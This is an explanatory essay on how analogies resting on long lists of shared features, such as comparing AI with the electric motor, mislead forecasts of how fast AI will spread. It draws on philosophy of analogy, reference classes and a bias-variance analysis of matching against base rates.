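# How Feature-Rich Analogies Mislead Forecasts About AI

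## What is a feature-rich analogy, and how does it become a forecast?

Forecasting by analogy means finding a past case with a known outcome, arguing that a new case resembles it, and expecting a similar outcome. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) lists it among the common methods of technology forecasting and groups it with trend extrapolation because both rely on historical data. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often take this form, with electricity, nuclear weapons or the internet as the past case. Some rest on a single resemblance and others on many matching details, which tend to make a forecast look better founded.

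An invented example will introduce the terms. Suppose an analyst writes:

> AI resembles the electric motor in seven ways. Both serve almost every industry. Private firms developed both. Both depend on costly infrastructure, power stations for motors and data centres for AI. Both fell quickly in price. A few large suppliers dominated the early market for each. At first, few workers knew how to use either. Both made people afraid for their jobs. The electric motor took thirty years to spread through industry, so AI will take about thirty years.

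(The thirty years is a round number, picked for the example.)

The electric motor is the *source case*, the past case with a known outcome. The spread of AI through industry is the *target case*, the new case whose outcome the analyst wants to forecast. A *feature* is any property that can be used to compare two cases, and the analyst has listed seven. A *feature-rich analogy* is a forecast, like this one, that draws on one or a few source cases and is justified by a long list of shared features. A feature is *relevant* if it bears on the outcome, through a cause or a tested correlation. Costly infrastructure plausibly bears on how fast a technology spreads. Fear for jobs may or may not, and the analyst hasn't shown which.

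### The form of the inference

Without its subject matter, the argument looks like this:

1. The source and the target share features F1, F2, …, Fk.
2. The source had outcome O.
3. So the target will probably have outcome O, or something close to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives nearly the same schema and emphasises that the conclusion never follows with certainty. The premises only give it some support, and how much varies enormously between arguments of identical form. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both, and within the limits of the idealisation that inference is close to a proof. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He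 concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" they had inhabitants. Nobody has found an acceptable rule for working out the degree of support from a list of similarities, so the strength of the "probably" in step 3 has to come from something other than the argument's form.

Step 1 also mentions only the matches. The economist John Maynard Keynes proposed a fuller accounting in 1921. The *positive analogy* is the set of features that the two cases share, and the *negative analogy* is the set of known differences. The *neutral analogy* is the set of facts about the source that are not yet known to have or lack a counterpart in the target.

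The seven features of the motor argument are all positive analogy. A known difference is that somebody had to build and install every motor, whereas an AI model can reach users over existing networks. Now suppose that factories gained little from motors until their owners had rebuilt the floor plan around them. We don't know whether firms will likewise gain little from AI until they have rebuilt how they work, so this question is part of the neutral analogy. If rebuilding was what took the thirty years, the question matters more than the seven matches together. The outcome is also part of the neutral analogy, since nobody knows how long AI will take. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected Reid's argument on similar grounds, because people knew too little about the other planets, and the unknown properties could easily be the ones that decide whether anything lives there.

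Historians who advise governments have turned this sort of accounting into a routine. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the version that Richard Neustadt and Ernest May published in 1986. Decision-makers first list what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody suggests an analogy, they write down its likenesses and differences, and May advised further discussion unless they could name at least three of each. NASA has a similar checklist in its guidance on using history. Neustadt and May's model case was the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, long before they wrote down the method. President Kennedy's advisers seriously considered the comparison between a surprise American air strike on Cuba and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped turn Kennedy against a hasty strike. They dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin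 blockade as less instructive. A checklist like this at least makes the differences explicit, though the people using it still have to judge which entries matter.

Before any listing starts, though, somebody has to think of a source case. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a match between systems of relations, whether or not the things related look alike. A good source for the spread of AI would then be a case in which the same causes held adoption back, even if the technology looked nothing like AI. But people mostly recall cases that resemble the new one on the surface. Trench and Minervino (2015), whose experiment Gentner describes, asked people to make a persuasive argument about a scenario analogous to a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also looked like the film on the surface, 70% of participants retrieved and used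 the film, compared with 30% when it did not.

This need not ruin the analogy. Gentner points out that surface and relational similarity often go together in ordinary life, and that experts get better at recalling cases by their structure. But an analyst who thought of the electric motor because it looks like AI will easily find seven matching features, so the list may be long partly because of how the case came to mind.

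### Forecasting, explaining and suggesting ideas

A long list of shared features is a problem for only some uses of analogy. A teacher might compare electric current to water in a pipe to give students a usable picture of current. The comparison succeeds if they form that picture, and the teacher can correct it where current behaves differently from water.

Other analogies suggest something to investigate. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds as treatments for spasms when he saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects too, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans showed that it was an effective painkiller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that calling such a hypothesis "plausible" can mean either that it has passed a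 first screening and deserves a closer look, or that it has a certain probability. Schaumann's guess had to be plausible only in the first sense to be worth testing.

Benjamin Franklin used a feature-rich analogy to predict how lightning would behave. In 1749 he listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of the light, the crooked path, the noise, the melting of metals and the sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid, so he expected it to attract lightning too, and he called for an experiment to find out. He was right, although he knew of no cause that connected the twelve similarities to the attraction to pointed metal.

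Someone who forecasts the spread of AI over thirty years has no such experiment to run and can only wait. Readers have to decide how far to believe the forecast, and perhaps spend money or pass laws based on it, while the analogy is still their only evidence. An analogy used as a forecast therefore needs to be "plausible" in the stronger sense, which comes with a probability. Writers can easily slide from one use to the other. A writer may bring in the electric motor to explain what a general-purpose technology is, then a few pages later use it to predict when AI will spread.

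### Four ways to forecast from what is already known

A feature-rich analogy competes with other methods, and they differ mainly in what the forecaster has to have in hand.

Forecasting from **one closely matched case** takes the least information, only a single known outcome and some grounds for calling the two cases alike. The forecaster predicts the same outcome for the new case, as the analyst did with the thirty years. In *Deciding How to Decide*, a guide for business executives, Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013) warn that it is natural to fixate on whichever analogy best supports what one already wants to do.

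**Weighting several cases by similarity** requires a sample of past cases, their outcomes, and a rating of how closely each case resembles the target. The forecast is the average outcome, with more similar cases given more weight. Suppose the analyst starts with the motor, which took 30 years to spread, and adds two technologies that took 20 and 10 years. If the analyst rates their similarity to AI at 5, 3 and 2 respectively, the forecast is (5 × 30 + 3 × 20 + 2 × 10) ÷ 10, or 23 years. Courtney and colleagues describe a version for films, in which ordinary moviegoers read a short summary of a new film's plot and stars and rated its similarity to earlier releases. The forecast was a weighted average of the earlier films' revenues. In a related procedure, from Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), experts list and rate the analogies, and an administrator derives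 the forecast from their answers. Many machine-learning forecasts are also weighted combinations of past outcomes, as Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber point out in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*.

A **reference class** is a set of past cases chosen by a rule, and its **base rate** is the share of those cases that had a given outcome, for instance the share of industrial technologies that took more than twenty years to reach half of all firms. Calculating the base rate requires knowing the outcome of every case in the class. The details of the case being forecast matter only for deciding whether it belongs in the class. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) recommend asking "how long do such projects usually last?" as well as what might go wrong with the project at hand.

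They also show that picking the class takes judgement. To predict the sales of a new book, a publisher could look at other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. The broadest class gives the most reliable statistics but mixes very different books. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but the new one could easily sell far more or far less than any of them.

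Kahneman and Tversky also want the publisher to use what is particular about the book. An editor might find a manuscript more impressive than 95% of similar books, and the intuitive forecast would then put its sales in the top 5% as well. Since sales are hard to predict from an editor's impression, a better forecast lies between the intuitive one and the average for similar books. The weaker the link between impressions and sales, the closer the forecast should be to the average. They offered their full procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically, but the statistical principle behind it does not depend on that evaluation.

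**A causal model** needs the most information. The forecaster has to know which factors produce the outcome, how they combine, and what values they take in the target case. Courtney and colleagues suggest checking whether one can confidently state a set of "if-then" sentences about the decision. McDonald's can do this when it picks a site for another American restaurant, because it knows how traffic, local demographics, property prices and nearby competitors affect sales. Courtney and colleagues think executives can't do this for the great majority of strategic decisions, and for those they recommend turning to several past cases.

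In practice the methods blend. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) presents its similarity-weighted method as a combination of case-based reasoning and reference classes. A feature-rich analogy is usually a forecast from a single matched case, but it can be mistaken for a causal model because a list of seven features reads rather like a list of seven reasons. A causal model would need an estimate of how much each feature speeds or slows the spread, and the motor argument gives none.

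The methods also differ in how much they rely on the forecaster's judgement. *Clinical judgement* means combining the information about a case mentally, without a stated rule, and the term is also used well outside medicine. *Mechanical prediction*, also called actuarial or statistical prediction, means combining the information by a fixed rule, formula or table. The motor argument is clinical judgement. The weighted average mixes the two, because people supply the ratings and a formula combines them.

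### Overfitting and free choices

*Overfitting* means fitting a rule to accidental details of the known cases, so that it describes the past well but predicts new cases badly. Explaining the motor's thirty years by all seven features gives a perfect fit, but almost any seven features would fit a single case. The investment paper *The Virtue of Transparency* describes the usual view in classical statistics, which is that overfitting arises when there are too many predictive variables for the number of observations. The motor argument has seven variables and one observation. The standard safeguard is an *out-of-sample test*, which checks a rule on cases that were not used to make it. An analyst could check whether other technologies with the same seven features also took about thirty years.

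*Free choices* are decisions about cases, features and weights that the forecaster could defensibly have made differently. Statisticians call them researcher degrees of freedom, and making them requires no dishonesty. The analyst chose the electric motor but could have chosen the telephone or the spreadsheet. The analyst also chose how to word each feature. "Depends on costly infrastructure" is a match, while "needs new wiring in every building" would have been a difference, though both describe the same history. There are also many places to look for features. The forecaster Joseph Martino, whom the National Research Council cites, proposed nine dimensions for technology forecasts, from the technological and economic to the religious and ecological, and a patient analyst could find several matches under each.

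Forecasters also have free choices when they pick a reference class. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* argues against treating the base rate as a neutral starting point, because someone first has to decide which events count as similar.

### Accuracy or confidence?

A relevant detail should improve a forecast. Knowing a patient's age helps a doctor predict survival, and knowing what slowed the electric motor teaches an analyst something about technologies that face the same obstacle. But details may not help when people collect them without knowing which ones are relevant. Kahneman and Tversky observed that knowing a case well can make it seem unique, which hides the relevance of base rates.

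Experiments on judgement give a further reason for doubt. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which people who received more information about a question gained more confidence than accuracy. *Additional information*, a chapter on the same phenomenon, gives figures from another experiment. With ten variables, the participants predicted correctly 17% of the time but expected to be right 24% of the time. With forty, they were still right 17% of the time but expected to be right more than 30% of the time.

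Those participants were digesting facts about the case in front of them, which is somewhat different from matching it to a past one, so the results may not apply to forecasts made by analogy. But they do give us reason to ask whether adding an eighth matching feature to the seven makes an analyst's AI forecast more accurate, or only makes the analyst more sure of it.

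## Why is a long list of similarities weak evidence?

Logic textbooks commonly teach that every similarity between two cases strengthens an analogy between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle and Hume thought so too. Mill agreed, except about similarities we know to be irrelevant, which he said add nothing. If they were right, the seven matches between AI and the electric motor would give the analogy some support, even though the analyst never showed that any of them affects how fast a technology spreads.

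The rule is easy to write as a formula in which support for the conclusion rises with the number of shared features and falls with the number of known differences. An observation by the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows how this formula fails. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is the same length as" between line segments. Each holds between a thing and itself, holds in both directions, and, if it holds between A and B and between B and C, also holds between A and C. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, so the formula gives some support to the absurd idea that line segments of equal length do too.

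We can dismiss the swan comparison because we already know that being the same colour has nothing to do with flocking. When we compare AI with the electric motor, we often don't know which similarities are irrelevant.

### Every pair shares the same number of features

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe published a more general objection to counting, which he called the theorem of the ugly duckling. If we simply count shared features, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

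The proof treats each feature as a class of things. "Runs on electricity", for instance, corresponds to the class of everything that runs on electricity. Suppose the world contains only four objects: AI, the electric motor, the telephone and a teapot. To form a class, we decide for each object whether it is in or out. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible classes, including the empty one. If AI and the motor must both be in, we have only the telephone and the teapot left to decide on, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 classes. The same goes for AI and the teapot:

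| Pair | Classes that contain both |
|---|---|
| AI and motor | {AI, motor}, {AI, motor, telephone}, {AI, motor, teapot}, all four objects |
| AI and teapot | {AI, teapot}, {AI, teapot, motor}, {AI, teapot, telephone}, all four objects |

There are 2^n possible classes of n objects, and any two distinct objects are both in exactly 2^(n−2) of them, a quarter of the total. Subtracting the differences doesn't help, because the number of differences is also the same for every pair. With four objects, four of the sixteen classes contain AI but not the motor, and four contain the motor but not AI.

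{AI, teapot} isn't a real feature, but anyone who excludes it has decided that some features count and others don't before counting any. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, examines several ways to avoid the conclusion that a raven is as much like a writing desk as it is like a magpie. One is to accept only some properties, excluding any built out of "or" or "not". Blumson argues that the philosopher David Armstrong's influential version of this idea leaves each thing with at most one property, so no two different things resemble each other at all. Blumson's own solution is to keep the properties but weight them by how natural or important they are.

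*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) proposes another weighting, in which a feature counts for more if a shorter computer program can specify it. Some pairs of things then come out more similar than others, which doesn't happen when all features count equally. Both proposals repair the general notion of similarity, but neither was made for forecasting. For example, "runs on electricity" is a fairly natural and simple feature, but it may have no bearing on how fast a technology spreads.

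Even simplicity depends partly on the vocabulary we start with. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated the ugly duckling and a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman as cases of the same general theorem. In Goodman's puzzle, a stone is "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the rest. "Grue" sounds contrived to us, but somebody who had grown up with it would need a similarly roundabout definition of "green".

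### Similar in what respect?

Goodman also attacked similarity directly in a 1972 essay. The French edition, *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020), uses the example of luggage at an airport. A bystander may compare the bags by shape, colour and material. The pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Goodman accepts that similarity is definite once the context is fixed, much as motion is definite once we say what a thing moves relative to.

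Once an analyst specifies how two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. "AI is similar to the electric motor in that both depend on costly infrastructure" means only that both depend on costly infrastructure. The analyst might as well leave out the resemblance and argue directly that costly infrastructure slows adoption.

Goodman applies the same reasoning to prediction. If several measurements on a graph lie along a straight line, the next point would resemble them by falling on that line, but it would also resemble them if it fell far above the line, because some curve passes through it and all the earlier points. Goodman remarks that we can be sure the future will resemble the past in some respect, but that doesn't tell us in which respect.

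So a forecaster needs the relevant features. A small invented example shows what this means in numbers. An analyst has records of twenty past technologies, ten that spread slowly and ten that spread fast. Before looking at any features, the analyst gives AI a 50% chance of spreading slowly. The records then show how many technologies in each group had three of the features that AI shares with the motor:

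| Feature shared by AI and the motor | Slow technologies with it | Fast technologies with it | Chance that AI is slow, given this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly infrastructure | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8/12 = 67% |
| Fear for jobs | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6/12 = 50% |
| Rapid fall in price | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3/12 = 25% |

Fear for jobs was equally common in both groups, so it does not change the forecast. The analyst could add nine more features unrelated to speed and still be at 50%. The fall in price counts against the motor argument. AI shares this feature with the motor, which spread slowly, but most technologies with falling prices spread fast, so sharing it makes a slow spread of AI less likely. The counting rule would still score it as one more point in favour of the argument.

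A list can also contain the same similarity twice. Blumson points out that two shapes with three sides and three angles share one similarity, not two, because neither property can occur without the other. "Costly infrastructure" and "a few large suppliers" overlap less, but if only large firms can afford the infrastructure, the second match adds little to the first.

A longer list is more likely to include something relevant, so Mill might argue that it still helps when nobody has such records. But it is also more likely to include something like the fall in price.

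### Connecting the features with the outcome

The philosopher Mary Hesse held that in a good analogy, the similarities must be connected to the outcome being predicted. In the 1960s she set out analogies as a table, with the source in one column and the target in the other. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the columns, such as the fact that the Earth and Mars both have moons. Vertical relations hold within a column, such as any link on Earth between having a moon and supporting life. Thomas Reid's argument for life on other planets consisted almost entirely of horizontal relations.

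Hesse required that the shared features be causally related to the outcome in the source, that the target have all the source's essential features, and that the two cases have some observable similarities. For example, physicists once found it fruitful to compare heat to a flowing fluid, but on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

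Her conditions are somewhat too strict. Mathematicians reason by analogy without causes or observable likenesses, and the causal condition would have ruled out Benjamin Franklin's correct prediction about lightning. Franklin's twelve similarities are probably the best case for a long list. His prediction may have succeeded because the similarities were signs that lightning and the laboratory's "electrical fluid" were the same thing, so that whatever was true of one would be true of the other. That explanation doesn't support an analogy between AI and the electric motor, since nobody thinks that AI is a kind of electric motor.

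The philosopher Paul Bartha has proposed a more flexible test. The person making the argument first has to explain how the shared features are connected with the outcome in the source, whether by cause, proof, statistical correlation or something else. The features that are essential to that connection are the critical ones. The argument passes if at least one critical feature is known to have a counterpart in the target and none is known to lack one.

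Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, illustrates this with rectangles and boxes. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. We can assess this guess by looking at the proof for rectangles. If the perimeter is fixed, the two sides x and y add up to a constant c, so the area is x(c − x). Calculus shows that this is largest when x = c/2, so the sides are equal. The proof uses a formula for area, a fixed perimeter and a theorem about maxima. Boxes have counterparts for all three, so the guess is a good one, regardless of how many other features boxes share with rectangles.

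For the electric motor, the equivalent of the proof would be an explanation of why it took thirty years. Suppose the reasons were costly infrastructure and the need to rebuild factories. Then five of the seven matches are irrelevant unless they contributed to one of those reasons. AI also needs infrastructure, and the need to reorganise is still part of the neutral analogy, so the argument passes Bartha's test. But passing only makes a conclusion worth investigating, which isn't enough to support a forecast.

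### Rules or facts?

John Norton, another philosopher, thinks no general test of this kind can work. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he begins with what he calls "bare analogy", the inference that if one thing has a property and a second thing resembles it in some way, the second has the property too. This permits far too many inferences. Dark areas on the Moon resemble seas but hold no water, and whales resemble fish but have no gills. Nineteenth-century physicists concluded that because light is a wave like sound, it must also travel through a medium, the ether, an idea physicists largely abandoned after Einstein.

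According to Norton, requiring a causal connection doesn't exclude these mistakes, because living under water really is connected with having gills, and sound does need a medium. More elaborate tests do better, but he argues that they always leave something to intuition, such as how to weigh the similarities against the differences.

Norton's alternative is to look for a fact about both cases that justifies the inference, which he calls the "fact of analogy". Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright spots in the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The spots grew and then merged with the sunlit part. Mountain peaks on Earth catch the morning sun in the same way while the plains below are still dark. Galileo concluded that the Moon had mountains, and calculated that the highest was about four miles tall. The inference was justified because the patterns on both bodies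 were shadows cast by straight rays of light, and the other similarities between the Earth and the Moon made no difference. Norton notes that Galileo could equally have used a head turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

Scientists also test such facts by measurement. Engineers measure the friction on a fluid in a pipe and use the Reynolds analogy to work out how fast the fluid loses heat, which is harder to measure. The analogy's modern form is the equation f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. Experiments showed that the equation roughly holds for gases in turbulent flow, but it fails for liquids and for any fluid in smooth flow.

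An analogy can predict one outcome well and another badly. The list of similarities is the same for both, so counting them can't show which prediction is better. Physicists in the 1930s modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. In a later textbook, John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed three similarities and some serious differences, and suspected that the analogy was "only very superficial". They then compared the model's predictions with measurements. The predictions were poor for the energy levels of excited nuclei but good for the point at which a nucleus becomes unstable enough to split.

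Bartha agrees with Norton that there is no universal formula, and that Norton's account fits Galileo well. But he objects that people often need to judge an analogy before anyone has found the underlying fact. For example, someone can see that the guess about cubes is promising without knowing the general theorem that covers both rectangles and boxes. Similarly, nineteenth-century physicists suspected that glowing hydrogen might give off light at frequencies in whole-number ratios, like the notes of a vibrating string. They were wrong, but Bartha thinks the idea deserved testing, and Norton's theory would have given them no grounds to test it. He therefore sees a role for general guidelines, and for the more specific ones that archaeologists and evolutionary biologists have developed.

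The disagreement matters less for forecasts than for science, because Bartha's examples are ideas that someone could later test or prove. A forecaster who can't run a test needs something closer to what Norton asks for.

A list of similarities can sometimes be strong evidence. Bartha borrows an example in which age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history together determine what a buyer will pay for a used car. If two cars match on all six, and the buyer values one at $8,000, the other is worth $8,000 to the same buyer. The matches are strong evidence because we know beforehand that these features determine the price.

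### Does it help to compare relations?

A long list of similarities may be weak evidence because it compares isolated features. Gentner's structure-mapping theory, developed in the 1980s, defines an analogy as a match between systems of relations. The atom resembles the solar system because small bodies circle a central one in both, although an electron looks nothing like a planet. According to the theory, people prefer relations that are connected, for example by a chain of causes, to a collection of separate ones, a preference Gentner calls *systematicity*. Once the relations are matched, anything connected to them in the source but missing from the target becomes a candidate inference.

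The motor argument would be stronger if the analyst replaced its seven separate matches with a causal explanation, such as "factories gained little until owners rebuilt them, but rebuilding was expensive, so most owners waited". Firms might put off using AI for the same reason, and the analyst could investigate this by asking them what they would have to change.

Systematicity, though, has a serious weakness as a measure of how far to trust an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so more favourable to life. But present-day Mars has more in common with Antarctica, including freezing temperatures, so the more systematic analogy favours life on Mars today over life on ancient Mars. The shared cold works against the outcome,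 as the falling price does in the technology example.

Someone also has to choose which relations to describe. Early versions of Gentner's computer program drew criticism for relying on descriptions that people had written by hand. Later versions can generate descriptions from ordinary text, which removes one opportunity to tailor them, but whoever wrote the text had already chosen what to mention. One historian may write that the cost of rebuilding factories slowed the motor's adoption, and another that falling prices sped it up. Both accounts are causal and coherent, but they suggest opposite forecasts for AI. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement about which abstractions to trust when forecasting AI.

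Gentner treats a candidate inference as tentative. It still has to be consistent with the mapping and with what we know about the target, and relevant to the purpose at hand. Researchers disagree about whether causal analogies need a different kind of reasoning from other analogies. Structure mapping seems most useful to a forecaster for finding a mechanism, which then needs its own evidence.

### One shared equation or ten likenesses

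Engineers who use water in pipes to study torsion, the twisting of a structure, don't need many similarities between the two. A twisted steel beam is solid and still, unlike water in a pipe, but the same equations describe both and determine the quantity the engineers want to know.

Electric current and water give a simpler case. The voltage difference along a wire equals the current times the wire's resistance. For an ideal fluid, the pressure difference along a pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant for that pipe. Doubling the pressure difference therefore doubles the flow, just as doubling the voltage doubles the current. Unlike current, water is wet and pours out of a cut pipe, but neither difference affects the prediction.

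AI and electricity both serve almost every industry, need costly infrastructure, grew out of scientific research, made a few founders famous, attracted speculative investment, frightened the public, caused accidents, led to calls for regulation, favoured large firms and inspired utopian books. Each of these ten similarities supports the forecast that AI will take as long to spread as electricity did only if electricity would have spread faster or slower without that feature. Infrastructure and the size of firms probably made a difference, but the utopian books probably didn't.

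Forecasters of AI are unlikely to find an equation for how technologies spread that is as reliable as the one for water in pipes. They could hope for something like the used-car rule, or at least for correlations tested on many past technologies. Electricity is only one case, so it can't establish such correlations.

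## How does matching on many details overfit the past?

An honest forecaster with no preferred answer can still do worse by matching on more details. Suppose the analyst again starts with records of forty past technologies and a fixed list of features, but the outcome is now whether each technology took more than twenty years to reach half of all firms. The analyst finds the technologies most like AI and expects AI to turn out as they did.

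### Analogies as weighted averages

Any forecast of this kind is a similarity-weighted average, like the earlier one that gave 23 years for AI. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2011), in *A similarity-based approach to prediction*, wrote the general formula:

forecast = w1 × y1 + w2 × y2 + … + wn × yn

Each y is the outcome of a past case, and each w is that case's weight. The motor argument gives the electric motor a weight of 1 and every other technology a weight of 0. The base rate gives each of the forty technologies a weight of 1/40. Other analogies fall in between, so choosing between an analogy and a base rate means choosing how unevenly to spread the weights.

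Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that many machine-learning forecasts also have this form, as do ordinary regressions. People usually read a regression as a sum of effects, such as one for costly infrastructure and another for falling prices. The same forecast can be rewritten as a sum over past cases, with weights that depend on how close each case is to the present one. The rewriting is exact for ordinary regression, for random forests and boosted trees (two methods that combine many decision trees), and for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients. It is more than 99% accurate for the usual kind of neural network. In a policy brief on the same work, Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and Göbel call such forecasts "quantifiable combinations of historical analogies".

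In a random forest, the weights on past cases are never negative and add up to 1, as in an ordinary average. In most of the other methods, the weights can add up to more or less than 1, and a past case very unlike the present can get a negative weight, so a high outcome in that case lowers the forecast.

Ridge regression with a single past case shows how the weights arise. Measure the outcome and every feature from their averages. The weight on the past case is then

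w = (x_new · x_old) ÷ (x_old · x_old + λ)

The dot means multiplying the two cases' values for each feature and adding up the results, and λ is the size of the penalty. Each yes/no feature is coded as +1 or −1. If the two cases match on all seven features and there is no penalty, w = 7/7 = 1, and the forecast copies the past outcome, as the motor argument does.

Suppose the analyst had instead recorded a hundred features, and AI matched the motor on sixty and differed on forty. The weight would be (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2. If technologies took 20 years on average and the motor took 30, the forecast for AI would be 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 22 years. A penalty of λ = 100 would halve the weight and lower the forecast to 21 years. The analyst who lists only the seven matches gets a weight of 1 because the calculation leaves out the differences.

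### Matching cases run out

Exact matches on many features are rare. Suppose that half of all technologies have each feature and that the features are independent. Each feature the analyst adds then halves the expected number of technologies that match AI. Out of forty technologies, the expected number that match on k features is 40/2^k, which is 5 for three features, 1.25 for five and 0.04 for ten. The analyst would need records of 5,120 technologies to expect five exact matches on ten features.

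Real features overlap, as costly infrastructure and a few large suppliers do, and this leaves more matches. A rare feature removes more than half.

Near matches are much easier to find than exact ones. If coin flips decided all ten features of all forty technologies, there would still be an 89% chance that at least one matched AI on eight or more. A match on eight features out of ten is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because even an honest search through random records will usually find one.

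Weather forecasters faced a shortage of matches long ago, when they tried to predict the weather by finding an earlier day with the same pattern. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, a Climate.gov article about the Pacific climate cycle that includes El Niño, cites a 1994 calculation by the meteorologist Huug van den Dool that it would take about 10^30 years to find two wind patterns that matched across the Northern Hemisphere to within measurement error. The article adds that any criteria for choosing past cases leave out something relevant, and that tiny differences in the ocean and atmosphere often grow quickly. Meteorologists who still forecast from past cases usually reduce the number of features before they search for a match.

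The analyst could try to learn from the records which features deserve the most weight. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019) showed in *Second-order induction in prediction problems* that one way of measuring similarity fits the past best when there are many observations and few relevant variables. When there are many variables relative to observations, several ways usually fit equally well, and finding them is computationally hard. So two analysts could study the same forty technologies, weight the features differently and choose different source cases, even if neither was trying to steer the result.

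### One perfect match against the base rate

Even if one past technology happens to match AI on every relevant feature, its outcome may be a worse forecast than the base rate.

To compare the two, we write the outcome as 1 if a technology spread slowly and 0 if it spread fast. We score a forecast by its squared error, the square of its difference from the outcome. Let p be the share of all technologies that spread slowly, and p(x) the share among technologies with the relevant features x. AI and its match have the same p(x), but chance affects each separately.

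1. The analyst who copies the match forecasts 0 or 1. The squared error is 1 if AI turns out differently from the match and 0 if it doesn't. The match could be slow and AI fast, which has probability p(x)(1 − p(x)), or the other way round, which has the same probability. Averaged over all kinds of technology, the expected error is 2E[p(x)(1 − p(x))], where E means "the average of".
2. The analyst who uses the base rate forecasts p every time. The expected error is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the outcome.
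3. That variance has two parts: p(1 − p) = E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] + Var(p(x)). The first part is the chance variation that remains among technologies with the same features. The second is the variation between technologies with different features, which is the part the features explain.
4. The match therefore has an error of twice the chance part, and the base rate has an error of the chance part plus the explained part. The match wins only if the explained part is larger, which means that the features explain more than half the variance of the outcome.

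Suppose first that 30% of technologies spread slowly, regardless of their features. If we forecast that a new technology will spread as its closest match did, the expected squared error is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, even if the two share every feature. This is twice the error from forecasting the 30% base rate, which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

If the features divide technologies into two equal halves, with a 0.1 chance of a slow spread in one half and a 0.9 chance in the other, the base rate is 0.5. The match then has a lower expected error than the base rate, at 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The features explain 64% of the variance in this case.

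Even features that most people would call highly relevant can explain less than half of the variance, which is too little for a match to forecast better than the base rate. If the chance of a slow spread were 0.2 in one half of the cases and 0.8 in the other, the features would make a slow spread four times as likely but explain only 36% of the variance. Forecasting from the match would then give an expected squared error of 0.32, against 0.25 for the base rate. The same threshold applies when the outcome is a number, such as the years a technology took to spread.

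The analyst can combine the two methods by starting at the base rate and moving part of the way towards the match. The best fraction to move is the share of the variance that the features explain, which is zero if the features are irrelevant. With chances of 0.2 and 0.8, a match that spread slowly should move the forecast from 50% to 50 + 0.36 × 50 = 68%. The expected error is then 0.22, lower than for either method alone. Kahneman and Tversky followed the same principle when they advised the publisher to pull an intuitive forecast back towards the average.

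But the analyst has to know how much the features explain, and can't learn that from one matched case. Estimating it takes many cases, and an analyst who has them can also average several matches.

### Bias and variance

In statistical terms, the match has less *bias* than the base rate but more *variance*. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the forecasts from every set of past cases the forecaster might have had. Variance is the error that comes from having one particular set. A third source of error, *noise*, is chance variation in the target case itself, which no forecast can remove.

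With chances of 0.1 and 0.9, the base rate is always 0.4 away from the true chance, so its squared bias is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. It has no variance if many cases went into it. The match has no bias, because matches of the same kind spread slowly at the true rate. But a single match is either slow or fast, which adds a variance of 0.09. Both forecasts also have 0.09 of noise.

| Chance of a slow spread in the two halves | Noise | Bias of the base rate, squared | Variance of the match | Total error, base rate | Total error, match |
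|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Averaging n matches divides the variance in the table by n, so in the middle row even two matches would beat the base rate (0.24 versus 0.25).

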